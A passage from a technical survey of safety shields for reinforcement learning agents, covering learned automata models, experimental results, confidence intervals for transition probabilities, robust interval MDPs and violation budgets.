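After training, exploration no longer requires optimism about untried actions. For the final shield, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues therefore redirect these actions to a state that violates the specification, which gives them a value of 0. The shield blocks any action whose value is below 0.95 times the best in that state, so it blocks untried actions wherever a tried action has a value above 0. If every action in a state is untried, the shield allows them all. A designer who wants a safe default in that case, such as an emergency stop, has to add one.

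Whether untried actions count as safe or unsafe also determines which merges are dangerous. RPNI never produces a model that contradicts the log, so a merge cannot erase a recorded fall. If untried actions count as safe, a merge can only add prohibitions, and a wrong one makes the shield too strict. If they count as unsafe, a merge can also lift prohibitions, because an action untried at one node takes on the other node's record. If the merge is wrong, the shield may allow an action the agent has never tried in that situation. With IOAlergia, wrong merges are dangerous under either convention because they also average the risks of the merged nodes.

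An action no longer counts as untried after one attempt. If that attempt succeeded, the learned probability of a good outcome is 1, the same as after 10,000 attempts that all succeeded.

### The theorem and the data it needs

Waga and colleagues prove that their shield is safe if the learned model abstracts the real system, meaning that everything that can happen in the real system is also possible in the model, with the same observations. Alshiekh and colleagues set essentially the same condition for a model built by hand.

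RPNI is guaranteed to learn a correct model once the log contains a "characteristic set", a collection of traces that shows every transition and distinguishes every pair of different states. Under a shield, the log may never contain one, however long training lasts. If two situations differ only in what follows an action that the shield blocks, the agent can't record the difference.

Waga and colleagues argue that the log needs to contain only the part of the characteristic set that concerns allowed actions. It will eventually contain that part if the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. The shield then blocks everything unsafe. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and it assumes that the agent keeps exploring, whereas most agents explore less as they learn.

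Mao and colleagues describe a similar convergence result for IOAlergia. With unlimited data, the learned structure becomes equivalent to the real one, and the highest and lowest probabilities of satisfying any linear temporal logic formula converge to the true values. The result requires that every action keeps being chosen, that traces can be arbitrarily long, and that the real system is deterministic in the sense above. A shield violates the first requirement by blocking actions, the 200-step episode limit in the experiments of Tappler, Pranger and colleagues violates the second, and an abstraction can violate the third.

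### Results with deterministic models

Waga and colleagues compared training without a shield, with their dynamic shield, and with safe padding on seven tasks. They trained 30 controllers for each combination of task and method, 630 in total. Safe padding, which Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening published in 2020, also learns an MDP during training and blocks actions that bring the agent too close to a possible violation. It uses observations directly as states, without merging any.

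The table gives the mean number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, followed by the share of safe episodes when the best controller from each run was tested for 30 episodes.

| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield | Final safe rate without shield | Final safe rate with dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid world with a second robot | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
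| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sidewalk robot | 374 | 428 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Car racing | 180 | 141 | 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dynamic shield had the fewest undesired episodes in every task, but the size of the reduction varied widely. It removed more than 99% of undesired episodes for the taxi, about 77% in car racing and only 12% for the self-driving car. For the sidewalk robot, the difference of about 100 episodes is small compared with the standard deviations of 386 and 314, so it could be due to chance.

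In the grid world, the final controllers trained with the dynamic shield were less safe than those trained without a shield, and their mean reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. The sidewalk robot's reward also fell, from 0.93 to 0.67. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration, which is consistent with RPNI's tendency to prohibit too much. In the other five tasks, the reward was highest with the dynamic shield, and in car racing it rose from 376 to 622.

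Safe padding did little better than no shield in most tasks. Waga and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of merging, because without it the agent has to experience each danger separately. But safe padding also counts a state as safe only if every action there is safe, so it often finds no safe action and lets the agent explore freely. Because the two methods differ in both respects, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from merging.

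Waga and colleagues also adapted the tasks to the method. They removed all randomness that the shield could not observe and had the racing car drive on one fixed course. The shield in that task received only a few facts taken from the colours of certain pixels, such as whether the car was on the road and which way the road curved. Learning the models also made runs longer, with the largest increase in the self-driving car task, where the whole run went from 14 minutes to 168.

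### Results with probabilistic models

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues tested their method on 24 grid worlds, in three layouts of eight sizes each. An agent had to reach a goal without entering a pit, and slippery tiles could push it sideways. They trained the agent for 30,000 episodes and learned a new model and shield after every 1,000. The shield had a lookahead of only two steps. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

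In the "zigzag" layout, the direct route to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made no difference in the three smallest versions. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently at the end of training, while shielded agents did better on average. Part of the benefit is indirect, because an agent that falls into fewer pits gets far enough to find the reward.

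In the largest zigzag world, the number of violations varied widely between repetitions right up to the end, which the averages don't show. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues suggest that some of the learned models had missed safety-relevant information, but they did not investigate further. Someone who trains a single agent may get a result far from the average, so it is worth checking that agent's learned model before relying on its shield.

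Results were steadier in the mazes with walls. The slippery tiles there are farther from the best route, so a shield can work well with less accurate probabilities. In the largest maze, shielded agents consistently reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not after 30,000. The gains appeared from the fourth maze size upward, where the learned model was smaller than the maze. In a small maze, the agent's table of action values is no larger than the safety model, so the agent can learn about the pits just as quickly.

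In the "slippery shortcuts" layout, the shield had almost no effect at any size on the reward or the number of violations. The pits were farther from the best paths, and the agents learned to avoid them without help.

Both methods learn what is dangerous from safety violations, as Tappler, Pranger and colleagues acknowledge, so neither study shows safe training. For a real robot, the first violations have to come from a simulator or existing logs of failures.

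### Better learners since then

Later work has mostly improved the learning algorithms rather than the shields. Von Berg and Aichernig made state merging in AALpy configurable, so users can define a new test or scoring rule in a few lines of Python. They show why this matters for safety with the example of a car alarm that fails to register a closing door in 10% of cases when the car is locked but open. They gave several algorithms the same 200 traces of 10 to 20 random inputs each.

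Standard IOAlergia merged too much and produced a model with one state too few. A version with evidence-driven scoring, which also checked each merge against the combined data, made only one mistake. It merged the armed state after the fault with the armed state of a working alarm. A third version used the fact that the number of lock and door actions so far determines whether the car is locked and whether it is open. It did not merge nodes that differed in either respect, but it made the same mistake. This distinction is hard to learn from so little data. With ε = 0.05, IOAlergia's test needs about 740 records at each node to tell a failure rate of 10% from zero, and the whole dataset had only about 3,000 steps.

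Another of their algorithms assumes a deterministic system with occasional recording errors. It learned a perfect model of the fault-free version of an alarm. That result is right if the deviations are noise, but a rare deviation may be the danger that a shield's model has to include.

Active learning addresses the lack of data by choosing which action sequences to run next. In *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) developed such a method for the same class of models as IOAlergia. It repeatedly runs chosen sequences to estimate what follows them, builds a candidate model and then searches for a test on which the model and the system differ. With about the same amount of data, it produced more accurate models than IOAlergia. However, the learner must be able to reset the system and run any sequence, including those that end in a crash,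 so for shields this is a method for simulators. The search for differences can also miss a rare transition. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), AALpy searches by random walks, or by going to a known state and continuing at random.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) adds model checking and statistical hypothesis testing to active learning to check safety formulas on systems without a known model. The method did better than an earlier approach, especially when the system was complex or the observations were limited. For continuous environments, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) clusters similar states, learns a first MDP from recorded traces and samples more traces with policies computed from that MDP. The method solved several standard control problems, but the paper leaves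 shielding to future work.

None of these methods bounds the error of a model learned from a given amount of data. *ProbGuard* (2025), which monitors agents based on language models, obtains a PAC guarantee from traces, but it assumes the states are observed and learns a Markov chain, a model without a choice of actions. Such a chain can be used to predict that a violation is likely, but not to rank alternative actions, which a shield must do. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* describes a 2026 research agenda for active automata learning that lists PAC guarantees for quantitative systems as an open challenge. The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have a PAC guarantee because their method starts from known states and learns only the transitions between them.

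## Putting confidence intervals around transition probabilities

When the designer knows the states, an MDP's transition probabilities can be estimated by counting. Suppose the agent has taken action a in state s a total of N times, and k of those attempts led to state s′. The ratio k/N is the maximum-likelihood estimate of T(s, a, s′), the value that makes the observed counts most probable. It is a point estimate, so one slip in 50 attempts and 1,000 slips in 50,000 both give 0.02.

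Take a robot that can cut a corner beside a stairwell. It slips into danger with probability 0.08 and is otherwise safe afterward. With a risk threshold of 0.05, a correct shield blocks this action. The designer doesn't know the 0.08 and records 50 attempts. The average number of slips is four, but the chance of seeing two or fewer is

0.92^50 + 50 · 0.08 · 0.92^49 + 1,225 · 0.08² · 0.92^48 ≈ 0.23

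In those 23% of datasets, the estimate is at most 0.04, and a shield that uses the estimate allows the action. With 500 attempts, the chance of this mistake falls below 1%, but it is still about one half for an action with a true risk of 0.051.

Some methods smooth the estimate. Brorholt and colleagues use

(k + w − 1) / (N + m(w − 1))

where m is the number of possible next states and w is a weight chosen in advance. The effect is as if the log contained w − 1 extra visits to each next state, and w = 1 gives k/N again. With their setting of w = 10 and two possible next states, even a log with no slips in 50 attempts gives 9/68, or about 0.13, so the shield blocks the corner. However, this caution depends on the number of next states. Smoothing pulls every estimate toward equal probabilities, which here means 0.5. If the same action had 20 possible next states and only one were dangerous,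 it would pull toward 0.05, and the shield would allow the action in the same 23% of datasets as before.

### An interval for one probability

A confidence interval with error rate d comes from a procedure that captures the true probability in at least a fraction 1 − d of all datasets. The simplest one uses Hoeffding's inequality and extends from k/N by the same distance in both directions. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give this half-width as

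h = √( ln(2/d) / (2N) )

For d = 0.05 and 50 attempts, h is 0.19, so one slip gives an upper limit of 0.21.

Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. centre this interval on a smoothed estimate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the distance between k/N and the true probability, so for a strict guarantee the half-width would have to increase by the distance between k/N and the smoothed estimate. With w = 10 and one slip in 50, that distance is 0.127.

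Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, and its half-width takes no account of the fact that the counts of rare events vary less. The Clopper-Pearson interval does. Its upper limit is the probability p at which k or fewer slips would have a chance of exactly d/2. For one slip in 50, that means solving

(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.107. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning applied to k or more slips, and is about 0.0005. A shield that uses the upper limit blocks the corner, although the point estimate is only 0.02.

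Whatever the number of attempts, this shield wrongly allows the action in at most 2.5% of datasets. With 50 attempts it never allows the action, because even a log without slips gives an upper limit of 0.071. But this means it would also block a perfectly safe action. The Clopper-Pearson limit drops to 0.05 only after 72 attempts without a slip, and the Hoeffding limit only after 738.

The interval in most introductory textbooks, k/N plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, is a poor choice for a shield. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns that intervals based on the normal approximation can fall well short of their stated confidence for rare events, even with very large samples. In the example, the textbook upper limit is below 0.08 whenever the log contains at most one slip, which happens in about 8% of datasets. If the log contains no slips, the upper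 and lower limits are both zero.

### One error budget for the whole model

A shield relies on all its intervals being correct at once. If a model has 1,000 transitions and each interval has a 5% error rate, about 50 intervals may not contain the true probability. The usual remedy is to apply the union bound, under which the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. To keep the total at or below 5%, a designer can give each of the 1,000 intervals an error rate of 0.005%. The resulting interval MDP then contains the true MDP with at least 95% confidence, and the guarantee of a shield computed for its worst case holds with the same confidence.

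The table shows what this does to the robot's corner.

| | d = 0.05, this action alone | d = 0.00005, its share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding upper limit after one slip in 50 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Clopper-Pearson upper limit after one slip in 50 | 0.107 | 0.235 |
| Attempts without a slip before the shield allows the action, Hoeffding | 738 | 2,120 |
| Attempts without a slip before the shield allows the action, Clopper-Pearson | 72 | 207 |

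Dividing the budget by 1,000 only triples the number of attempts, because d appears inside a logarithm. Precision costs far more. Solving the Hoeffding formula for N gives

N = ln(2/d) / (2h²)

For a half-width of 0.01 and d = 0.00005, the required number of samples is 10.6 / 0.0002, or about 53,000 for each state-action pair. If the 1,000 transitions belong to 500 pairs with two next states each, the whole model needs 26.5 million samples. Halving the width quadruples the number. An implementation that leaves out the square root in the half-width would stop at about 530 samples per pair, and its intervals would be ten times too narrow.

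A designer can often use fewer samples, because the interval only has to be narrow enough to separate an action's risk from the threshold. If an action slips in 2% of attempts and the threshold is 5%, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit falls below the threshold after about 750 attempts and the Hoeffding limit after about 5,900, even with the shared error budget.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also use the model's structure to reduce the number of samples needed. When an action has two possible next states, an interval for one probability determines the interval for the other, so the pair needs only one share of the budget. This reduces the 53,000 samples to about 49,500. Some transitions need no estimate because the graph shows that their probabilities cannot affect the result. In their experiments, better intervals and these structural savings together reduced the required samples by up to two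 orders of magnitude.

Pooling can help even more. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, add up the counts of transitions known to have the same probability. If 20 corners have the same floor and geometry, the robot needs 53,000 attempts in total instead of at each corner. But if one corner is more slippery than the rest, the pooled estimate understates its risk, as also happens when states are wrongly merged.

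Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which Meggendorfer and colleagues list as valid for every true probability. At the tiny error rates that the union bound produces, however, it can miss the true probability more often than permitted. With a permitted error of d = 0.00005, one slip in 50 trials gives a Wilson lower limit of about 0.00029. If the true probability of a slip is 0.00025, the interval misses it whenever at least one slip occurs. The chance of that is 1.2%, about 250 times the permitted error. A lower limit that is too high makes an action look safer than it is when the rare outcome is the safe one, such as recovery from a skid, though it does no harm when the rare outcome is dangerous. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this problem because its limits come from the exact binomial probabilities.

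### Linearly updating intervals

Because guaranteed intervals need so much data, some methods give up the guarantee. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, learn MDPs with linearly updating intervals, a technique from Bayesian statistics. Each transition starts with a prior interval and a pair of strengths, such as 5 and 10, which express how many samples the prior is worth. After N new samples, of which k led to the next state in question, each limit moves to

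new limit = (n · old limit + k) / (n + N)

Here n is the larger strength if the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and the smaller one if they conflict, so new data has more influence when there is a conflict. Both strengths then grow by N.

If the initial interval is 0.0001 to 0.9999, one slip in 50 attempts narrows it to 0.017 to 0.183. The upper limit lies between the Clopper-Pearson limit for this action alone and the higher limit with the shared budget. It falls quickly as data accumulate, and for an action that slips in 2% of attempts, it drops below the threshold of 0.05 after about 320 attempts.

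The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the random error of the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so the interval eventually becomes narrower than the error. If the robot's 1,000 attempts at the corner arrive in a single update, the interval is about 0.01 wide and contains the true probability of 0.08 in only about 40% of datasets. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.001 wide and contains the true probability in about 14% of datasets, and in more than a third its upper limit is too low. This makes little difference at the corner, because 0.08 is far from the threshold. Near the threshold, a shield built from these intervals makes almost the same mistakes as one built from point estimates.

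In experiments on several standard environments, Suilen and colleagues needed fewer runs to find the best policy with linearly updating intervals than with the alternatives, including Hoeffding intervals and smoothed point estimates. Policies computed from the point estimates often performed worse than the learned model predicted, while predictions from the intervals were mostly cautious.

The intervals can also follow a changing environment if the designer caps the strengths, so that old data never completely outweigh new data. In one test, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities of an environment partway through learning. Only capped linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps sped up the recovery. Suilen and colleagues left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the guarantee is meaningless once the probabilities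 change.

### Transitions that never occurred

After N attempts without a slip, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is

1 − (d/2)^(1/N)

If a transition never occurs in N attempts, the upper confidence bound on its probability is roughly 3.7/N for d = 0.05. The bound is 0.071 after 50 attempts and 0.00074 after 5,000, but it never reaches zero, so counting alone cannot prove a transition impossible.

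If the designer doesn't know the transition graph, any action might lead to any state, so the worst case includes a small chance of jumping into danger from anywhere. The union bound also has to cover many more transitions. A model with 250 states and two actions has 125,000 possible transitions, even if only 1,000 of them exist. Dividing the same total error probability among all of them raises the number of samples needed per state-action pair from 53,000 to about 77,000.

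A known graph immediately removes the 124,000 impossible transitions and keeps the possible ones in the model even before they have been observed. For an untried action, Schnitzer and colleagues give the probability of each next state in the graph an interval from a tiny positive number to 1, so a worst-case shield treats the action as dangerous until data arrive.

A designer who doesn't know the transition graph can assume that every transition that exists has a probability of at least p_min. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower confidence bounds on the probabilities of all next states observed after an action. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any unseen transition would have a probability below p_min, so they can rule out all the unseen ones. For an action with a single observed outcome, and with the allowed error probability spread over 125,000 possible transitions, this takes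 about 1,500 samples if p_min is 0.01 and about 154,000 if it is 0.0001.

Like Ashok and colleagues, *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) treats knowing p_min as a light assumption. This is convincing when people designed the randomness, as in a video game or a randomised network protocol, because the developer can look up the smallest probability in the code.

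The p_min assumption is much less convincing for physical systems. Engineers usually have upper limits on failure rates, such as "at most one failure in a million uses", but p_min requires a lower limit on how often a brake fails if it can fail at all. A more reliable brake makes p_min smaller and the learning problem harder. Continuous disturbances may have no useful minimum. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, a drone can reach more distant cells with ever smaller probabilities, and a gust at least six standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about one in a billion.

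In such cases, a designer with a finite horizon can avoid using p_min by grouping all unseen outcomes into one and treating it as a violation. If every action has been tried 5,000 times and has always had the same outcome, the 95% limits add at most 0.00074 to the risk of each step, or 0.0074 over ten steps. Dividing the error budget among the actions raises these figures.

### Independent samples from a fixed environment

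All these guarantees assume that the samples of an action are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. In a true MDP, the samples are independent because the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). A log from a real system can violate these assumptions in ways that are not visible in the counts.

Suppose the corner's risk of 0.08 is an average over weather. On four days out of five the floor is dry and the robot slips with probability 0.002, and on the fifth it is wet and the probability is 0.392. The designer records 500 attempts on a dry day and sees one slip. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of 0.011, so the shield allows the action. On a wet day, 500 attempts would give an interval around 0.39. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the average risk almost every time, and on dry days its upper limit is too low.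 Because all 500 attempts share the same day's weather, recording more that day would only narrow the interval around 0.002.

Schnitzer and colleagues handle this situation by treating each set of conditions as a separate environment. For a simulated drone in varying wind, they learned one interval MDP for each of 300 sampled conditions and evaluated a fixed policy on all of them. They could then guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the policy's probability of completing its task falls below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of conditions. This guarantee assumes that future conditions come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so it would not cover a change of climate or a move to a windier site.

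The designer also has to fix the number of samples before looking at the data. If the designer recomputes a Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson interval after every attempt and stops as soon as the shield allows the action, the stated confidence no longer holds. Kueffner and colleagues proved that for some transition probabilities and small enough error rates, at least one of these intervals is certain to exclude the true probability if the recomputation continues forever.

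## Computing a shield that holds for every model in the intervals

An interval MDP contains many possible MDPs, and the designer doesn't know which is the true one, so a robust shield has to keep the agent safe in all of them.

### A game against the worst probabilities

Suilen and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. The agent picks an action, and the adversary picks the probabilities of the next states, using any values that lie in the intervals and sum to one. The next state is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. If the agent can keep the risk of a violation low in this game, it can do so in every MDP whose probabilities lie in the intervals.

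Write β(s) for the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from state s over an unlimited future. It is 1 in a bad state. In every other state

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed distributions μ of ( sum over s′ of μ(s′) · β(s′) ) ]

The right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator. It resembles the earlier recursion for safety values, but uses risk instead of safety and adds the adversary's choice. The risk is the smallest function that satisfies the equation.

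The adversary's best choice is easy to find when the uncertainty consists of intervals. Suilen and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the next states from worst to best and sets each one's probability to its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability in that order, raising each state's probability as far as its upper limit until none is left.

As an example, take a robot on a ledge that can be in the middle or at the edge:

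| Position and action | Next state | Interval | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, drive on | goal | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | edge | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Edge, steer back | middle | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.84 |
| | edge | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.12 |
| | fall | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Edge, drive on | goal | 0.75 to 0.99 | 0.97 |
| | fall | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.03 |

For steering back, the lower limits add up to 0.67, which leaves 0.33 to hand out. The fall takes 0.08 and reaches its upper limit of 0.10. The edge takes 0.20 and reaches 0.25. The middle gets the last 0.05, for a total of 0.65. This gives two equations:

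β(edge) = 0.10 + 0.25 · β(edge) + 0.65 · β(middle)

β(middle) = 0.30 · β(edge)

The solution is 0.180 for the edge and 0.054 for the middle. Driving on from the edge has a worst-case risk of 0.25, so steering back is safer. Under the point estimates, driving on is safer, with a risk of 0.03 compared with 0.049 for steering back, and the risk in the middle is only 0.006. With a risk threshold of 0.05, a robust shield blocks the robot from driving on from the middle, but a shield built from the point estimates allows it.

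Software usually solves such equations by starting with a risk of zero everywhere except in bad states and applying the operator repeatedly. The values approach the solution from below. After three rounds, the value in the middle is 0.0375, which is within the threshold, although the solution, 0.054, exceeds it. Stopping too early can therefore make a shield unsafe even if every interval is correct.

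Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this error by requiring a function whose values never rise when the operator is applied again. Any such function is an upper bound on the risk. For example, values of 0.06 for the middle and 0.19 for the edge pass this check, because the operator returns 0.057 and 0.187. The values after three rounds fail it, because the middle rises from 0.0375 to 0.045.

The calculation also assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. In the real environment, one unknown quantity may affect several actions. Suppose a drone can pass a mast on either side, and the wind blows it left with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. It crashes if the wind blows it toward the mast. A drone that picks its side by tossing a coin crashes with probability 0.5, whatever the wind probability is. An adversary that sets the wind probability separately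 for each side makes the risk 0.9 on both, so the calculation gives 0.9, which is safe but far too pessimistic. Suilen and colleagues note that accounting for arbitrary dependencies between states makes the problem NP-hard, which in practice makes it infeasible for large models.

### Why a threshold in each state is not enough

The simplest robust shield compares each action's worst-case risk with the risk threshold. Like the shield in the earlier chain example, it does not track the risks the agent has already taken.

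Suppose a robot passes 20 stairwells on its route. At each one it can take a detour without any risk or cut the corner with a worst-case risk of 0.05. The detours ahead are always available, so cutting any single corner has a worst-case risk of exactly 0.05. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it every time. A robot that cuts all 20 corners falls with a probability of up to

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

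| Corners cut | Worst-case probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.64 |

Intervals don't solve this problem, because they account only for errors in the estimated probabilities. If the designer knew that the risk at each corner was exactly 0.05, the intervals would shrink to single points and the total risk would still be 0.64. If the true risk at each corner is 0.03 and the upper limit is 0.05, the robot falls with probability 0.46.

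Heck and colleagues measured the effect in MDPs with exactly known probabilities. One of their shields does not use the history and allows any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's. In a power-management task where the risk over the whole run was limited to 0.01, this shield allowed practically every action of a reward-seeking agent, which violated the specification with probability 0.479, the same as without a shield. A shield that used the history kept the risk at 0.010 and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices.

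Lowering the threshold is a crude fix. Dividing 0.05 by the 20 stairwells gives 0.0025, and with this threshold the shield blocks every corner. But a robot that cuts one corner and then takes only detours stays within a total risk of 0.05. The shield can allow the first corner and block the second only if it keeps a record of what the robot has done.

### The violation budget

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues carries a number along the run, the violation budget, which is the risk that the agent may still take from the current state onward. It starts at p, the limit on the risk of the whole run. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′. This must be at least β(s′), because no policy can guarantee a lower risk from there. If the current budget is y, the shield allows the choice if

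max over allowed distributions μ of ( sum over s′ of μ(s′) · v(s′) ) ≤ y

The worst-case expected next budget must not exceed the current one. If the agent chooses its action at random, the rule applies to the average over the actions, weighted by their probabilities.

Take an agent with a budget of 0.10. An action leads to a state with β = 0.3 with a worst-case probability of 0.2, and otherwise to a state with β = 0.02. The smallest budgets that the agent can assign cost

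0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.02 = 0.076

The action uses 0.076 of the 0.10 budget, so the shield allows it. The agent can assign the remaining 0.024 as it likes. Adding 0.024 to both states gives them budgets of 0.324 and 0.044. Assigning it all to the likelier state raises that state's budget to 0.05 and leaves the other at 0.3. A budget may grow along one branch of the run, as it does here from 0.10 to 0.3, as long as the average across branches doesn't grow.

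A memoryless shield with a threshold of 0.10 also allows this action. One step later, in the likelier state, it again allows any action with a risk of up to 0.10, while the budget shield's limit is 0.044 or 0.05. In the riskier state, even the safest action has a risk of 0.3, so no action passes the memoryless shield's threshold. The budget shield has already reserved 0.3 of risk for this state. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that a memoryless shield can reach states where no action passes.

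The shield is safe because the expected budget never rises above p, whatever the adversary does, and the budget in a bad state is always 1. The probability of having reached a bad state by any given time is therefore at most the expected budget, which is at most p. The agent also never runs out of allowed actions, because it can always take the action with the lowest worst-case risk and assign β to each next state. The condition on β ensures that this choice fits any budget the agent can have.

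At the stairwells, a robot with an initial budget of 0.05 can cut one corner. A fall needs a budget of 1 and has a worst-case probability of 0.05, so the branch where the robot doesn't fall gets a budget of 0, and the robot has to take the detours from then on. With the same initial budget, the robot can also cut a corner with a worst-case risk of 0.08 if it does so with probability 0.625, since 0.625 · 0.08 = 0.05.

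Assigning budgets in advance also avoids the trade-off that Heck and colleagues proved. In their left-right example with a limit of 0.5, the agent assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, so the shield can allow the fatal action on the left and still block it on the right.

The experiments used a simpler rule. The learning algorithm picked at most two actions and the probability of each, and the program added the same amount to the budget of every next state, up to a maximum of 1. If even the smallest budgets were too high, the program switched to a precomputed safe choice. This rule is just as safe but more restrictive. In the left-right example, both sides get a budget of 0.5, so the agent can no longer take the fatal action on the left with probability 1.

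The budget, which comes from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, can slow learning because it adds a continuous quantity to the state and more choices to each action. In that paper's experiments, the shielded agents learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones in most tasks, and much more slowly when they had to find a way around lava.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) drops the model and replaces β with a neural network trained to predict future violations. Its limit on the expected cost during training therefore depends on the network's accuracy, which no number of samples establishes.

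### What the theorems require

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy that follows the shield's rule meets the safety specification in the unknown MDP. The theorem needs all of the following:

- The learned intervals contain the true probabilities for every state and action. This holds with the chosen confidence if the samples are independent, the environment stays the same during sampling, and the designer knows the transition graph or a correct p_min.
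- The safety abstraction is finite and exact. States that it merges must have the same labels, the same available actions and the same probabilities of moving into each group of states.
- The specification is a safety formula, and the model includes the automaton that tracks it.
- The function β is an upper bound of the kind described above, and its value in the initial state is at most p.
- The agent follows the rule at every step, including after training.

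The proof covers more than the theorem needs, because the adversary may choose new probabilities at every step, based on the whole history. Once the intervals are correct, the guarantee therefore still holds if the real probabilities change over time, provided they stay inside the intervals.

The limit applies to each episode separately, and the budget resets to p when a new one starts. With p = 0.05, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may have about 500 violations without breaking the guarantee. p has to be far smaller if each violation destroys a robot.

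A second theorem limits how much reward the shield costs compared with the best safe policy for the true MDP. Suppose that no step's reward exceeds Z in size and that each later step counts for less by a discount factor γ. The loss is then at most 2Zε / (1 − γ), where

ε = min over T of [ ε_β + γ^T + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ) ]

Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true next-state distribution and any distribution in the learned set. Δ is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risks in the learned and the true model, and ε_β comes from any inaccuracy in computing β. The margin κ is how far the worst-case risk of some cautious policy lies below p.

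The proof uses a policy that follows the best safe policy for the true MDP for T steps, then switches to the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. Switching to this cautious policy lowers the value by at most γ^T. In the learned model, the combined policy can exceed the risk limit by up to Tη + Δ. Following the cautious policy from the start in some runs offsets this excess, and the last fraction in the formula is the share of runs required.

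This second theorem also requires the value of β in the initial state to be strictly below p, so that a cautious policy with a margin exists. In addition, the sequence of abstract states and actions must determine the full states. Pac-Man without the dots meets this condition, because the player's path shows which dots are gone. The media-streaming task, one of the paper's test environments, doesn't meet it, because the abstraction leaves out how full a data buffer is, which changes at random and affects only the reward. The shield is still safe there, but the theorem doesn't bound the loss of reward.

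A version without discounting replaces T with a bound on the expected time until a run either fails or becomes permanently safe. It requires a finite MDP, a bound on the total reward, and a learned set whose members all have the same transition graph.

The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the intervals shrink, but its bound is too loose to be of much practical use. With γ = 0.99, a margin of κ = 0.02, an exact β and, generously, Δ = 0, an η of 0.001 gives a smallest possible ε of 0.97, which allows a loss of 97% of the range of possible returns. With η = 0.00001, the smallest possible ε is still 0.18, and Hoeffding intervals that narrow require tens of billions of samples per action. In the experiments, however, sample sizes of 20,000 or less were enough to bring the reward under the robust shield close to that under a shield with the true probabilities.

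### Shielding from a fixed dataset

Galesloot and colleagues consider a designer who wants to improve an existing policy, the baseline, using only a log recorded under it. A standard algorithm for this is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). In each state, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for every action that the log records there no more than a set number of times. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. Where data are scarce, the new policy is only as safe as the baseline.

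Their shield addresses this in four steps:

1. Build an interval MDP from the log and the known transition graph.
2. Compute for each action the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one first, assuming the safest choices afterward.
3. Block the action unless this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk threshold.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, spread their probability evenly over the allowed ones, and run SPIBB with the blocked actions forbidden.

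The shield guarantees, with a confidence of 90% in the experiments, that every allowed action has a continuation with a risk of at most θ. Galesloot and colleagues state that the shield is memoryless and ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable. They call a policy "θ-safe" if it uses only allowed actions, but its total risk can still exceed θ. With their usual threshold of 0.2, three risky steps in a row can lead to a violation with a probability of 49%. The 90% confidence level isn't strict, because the intervals are centred on smoothed estimates.

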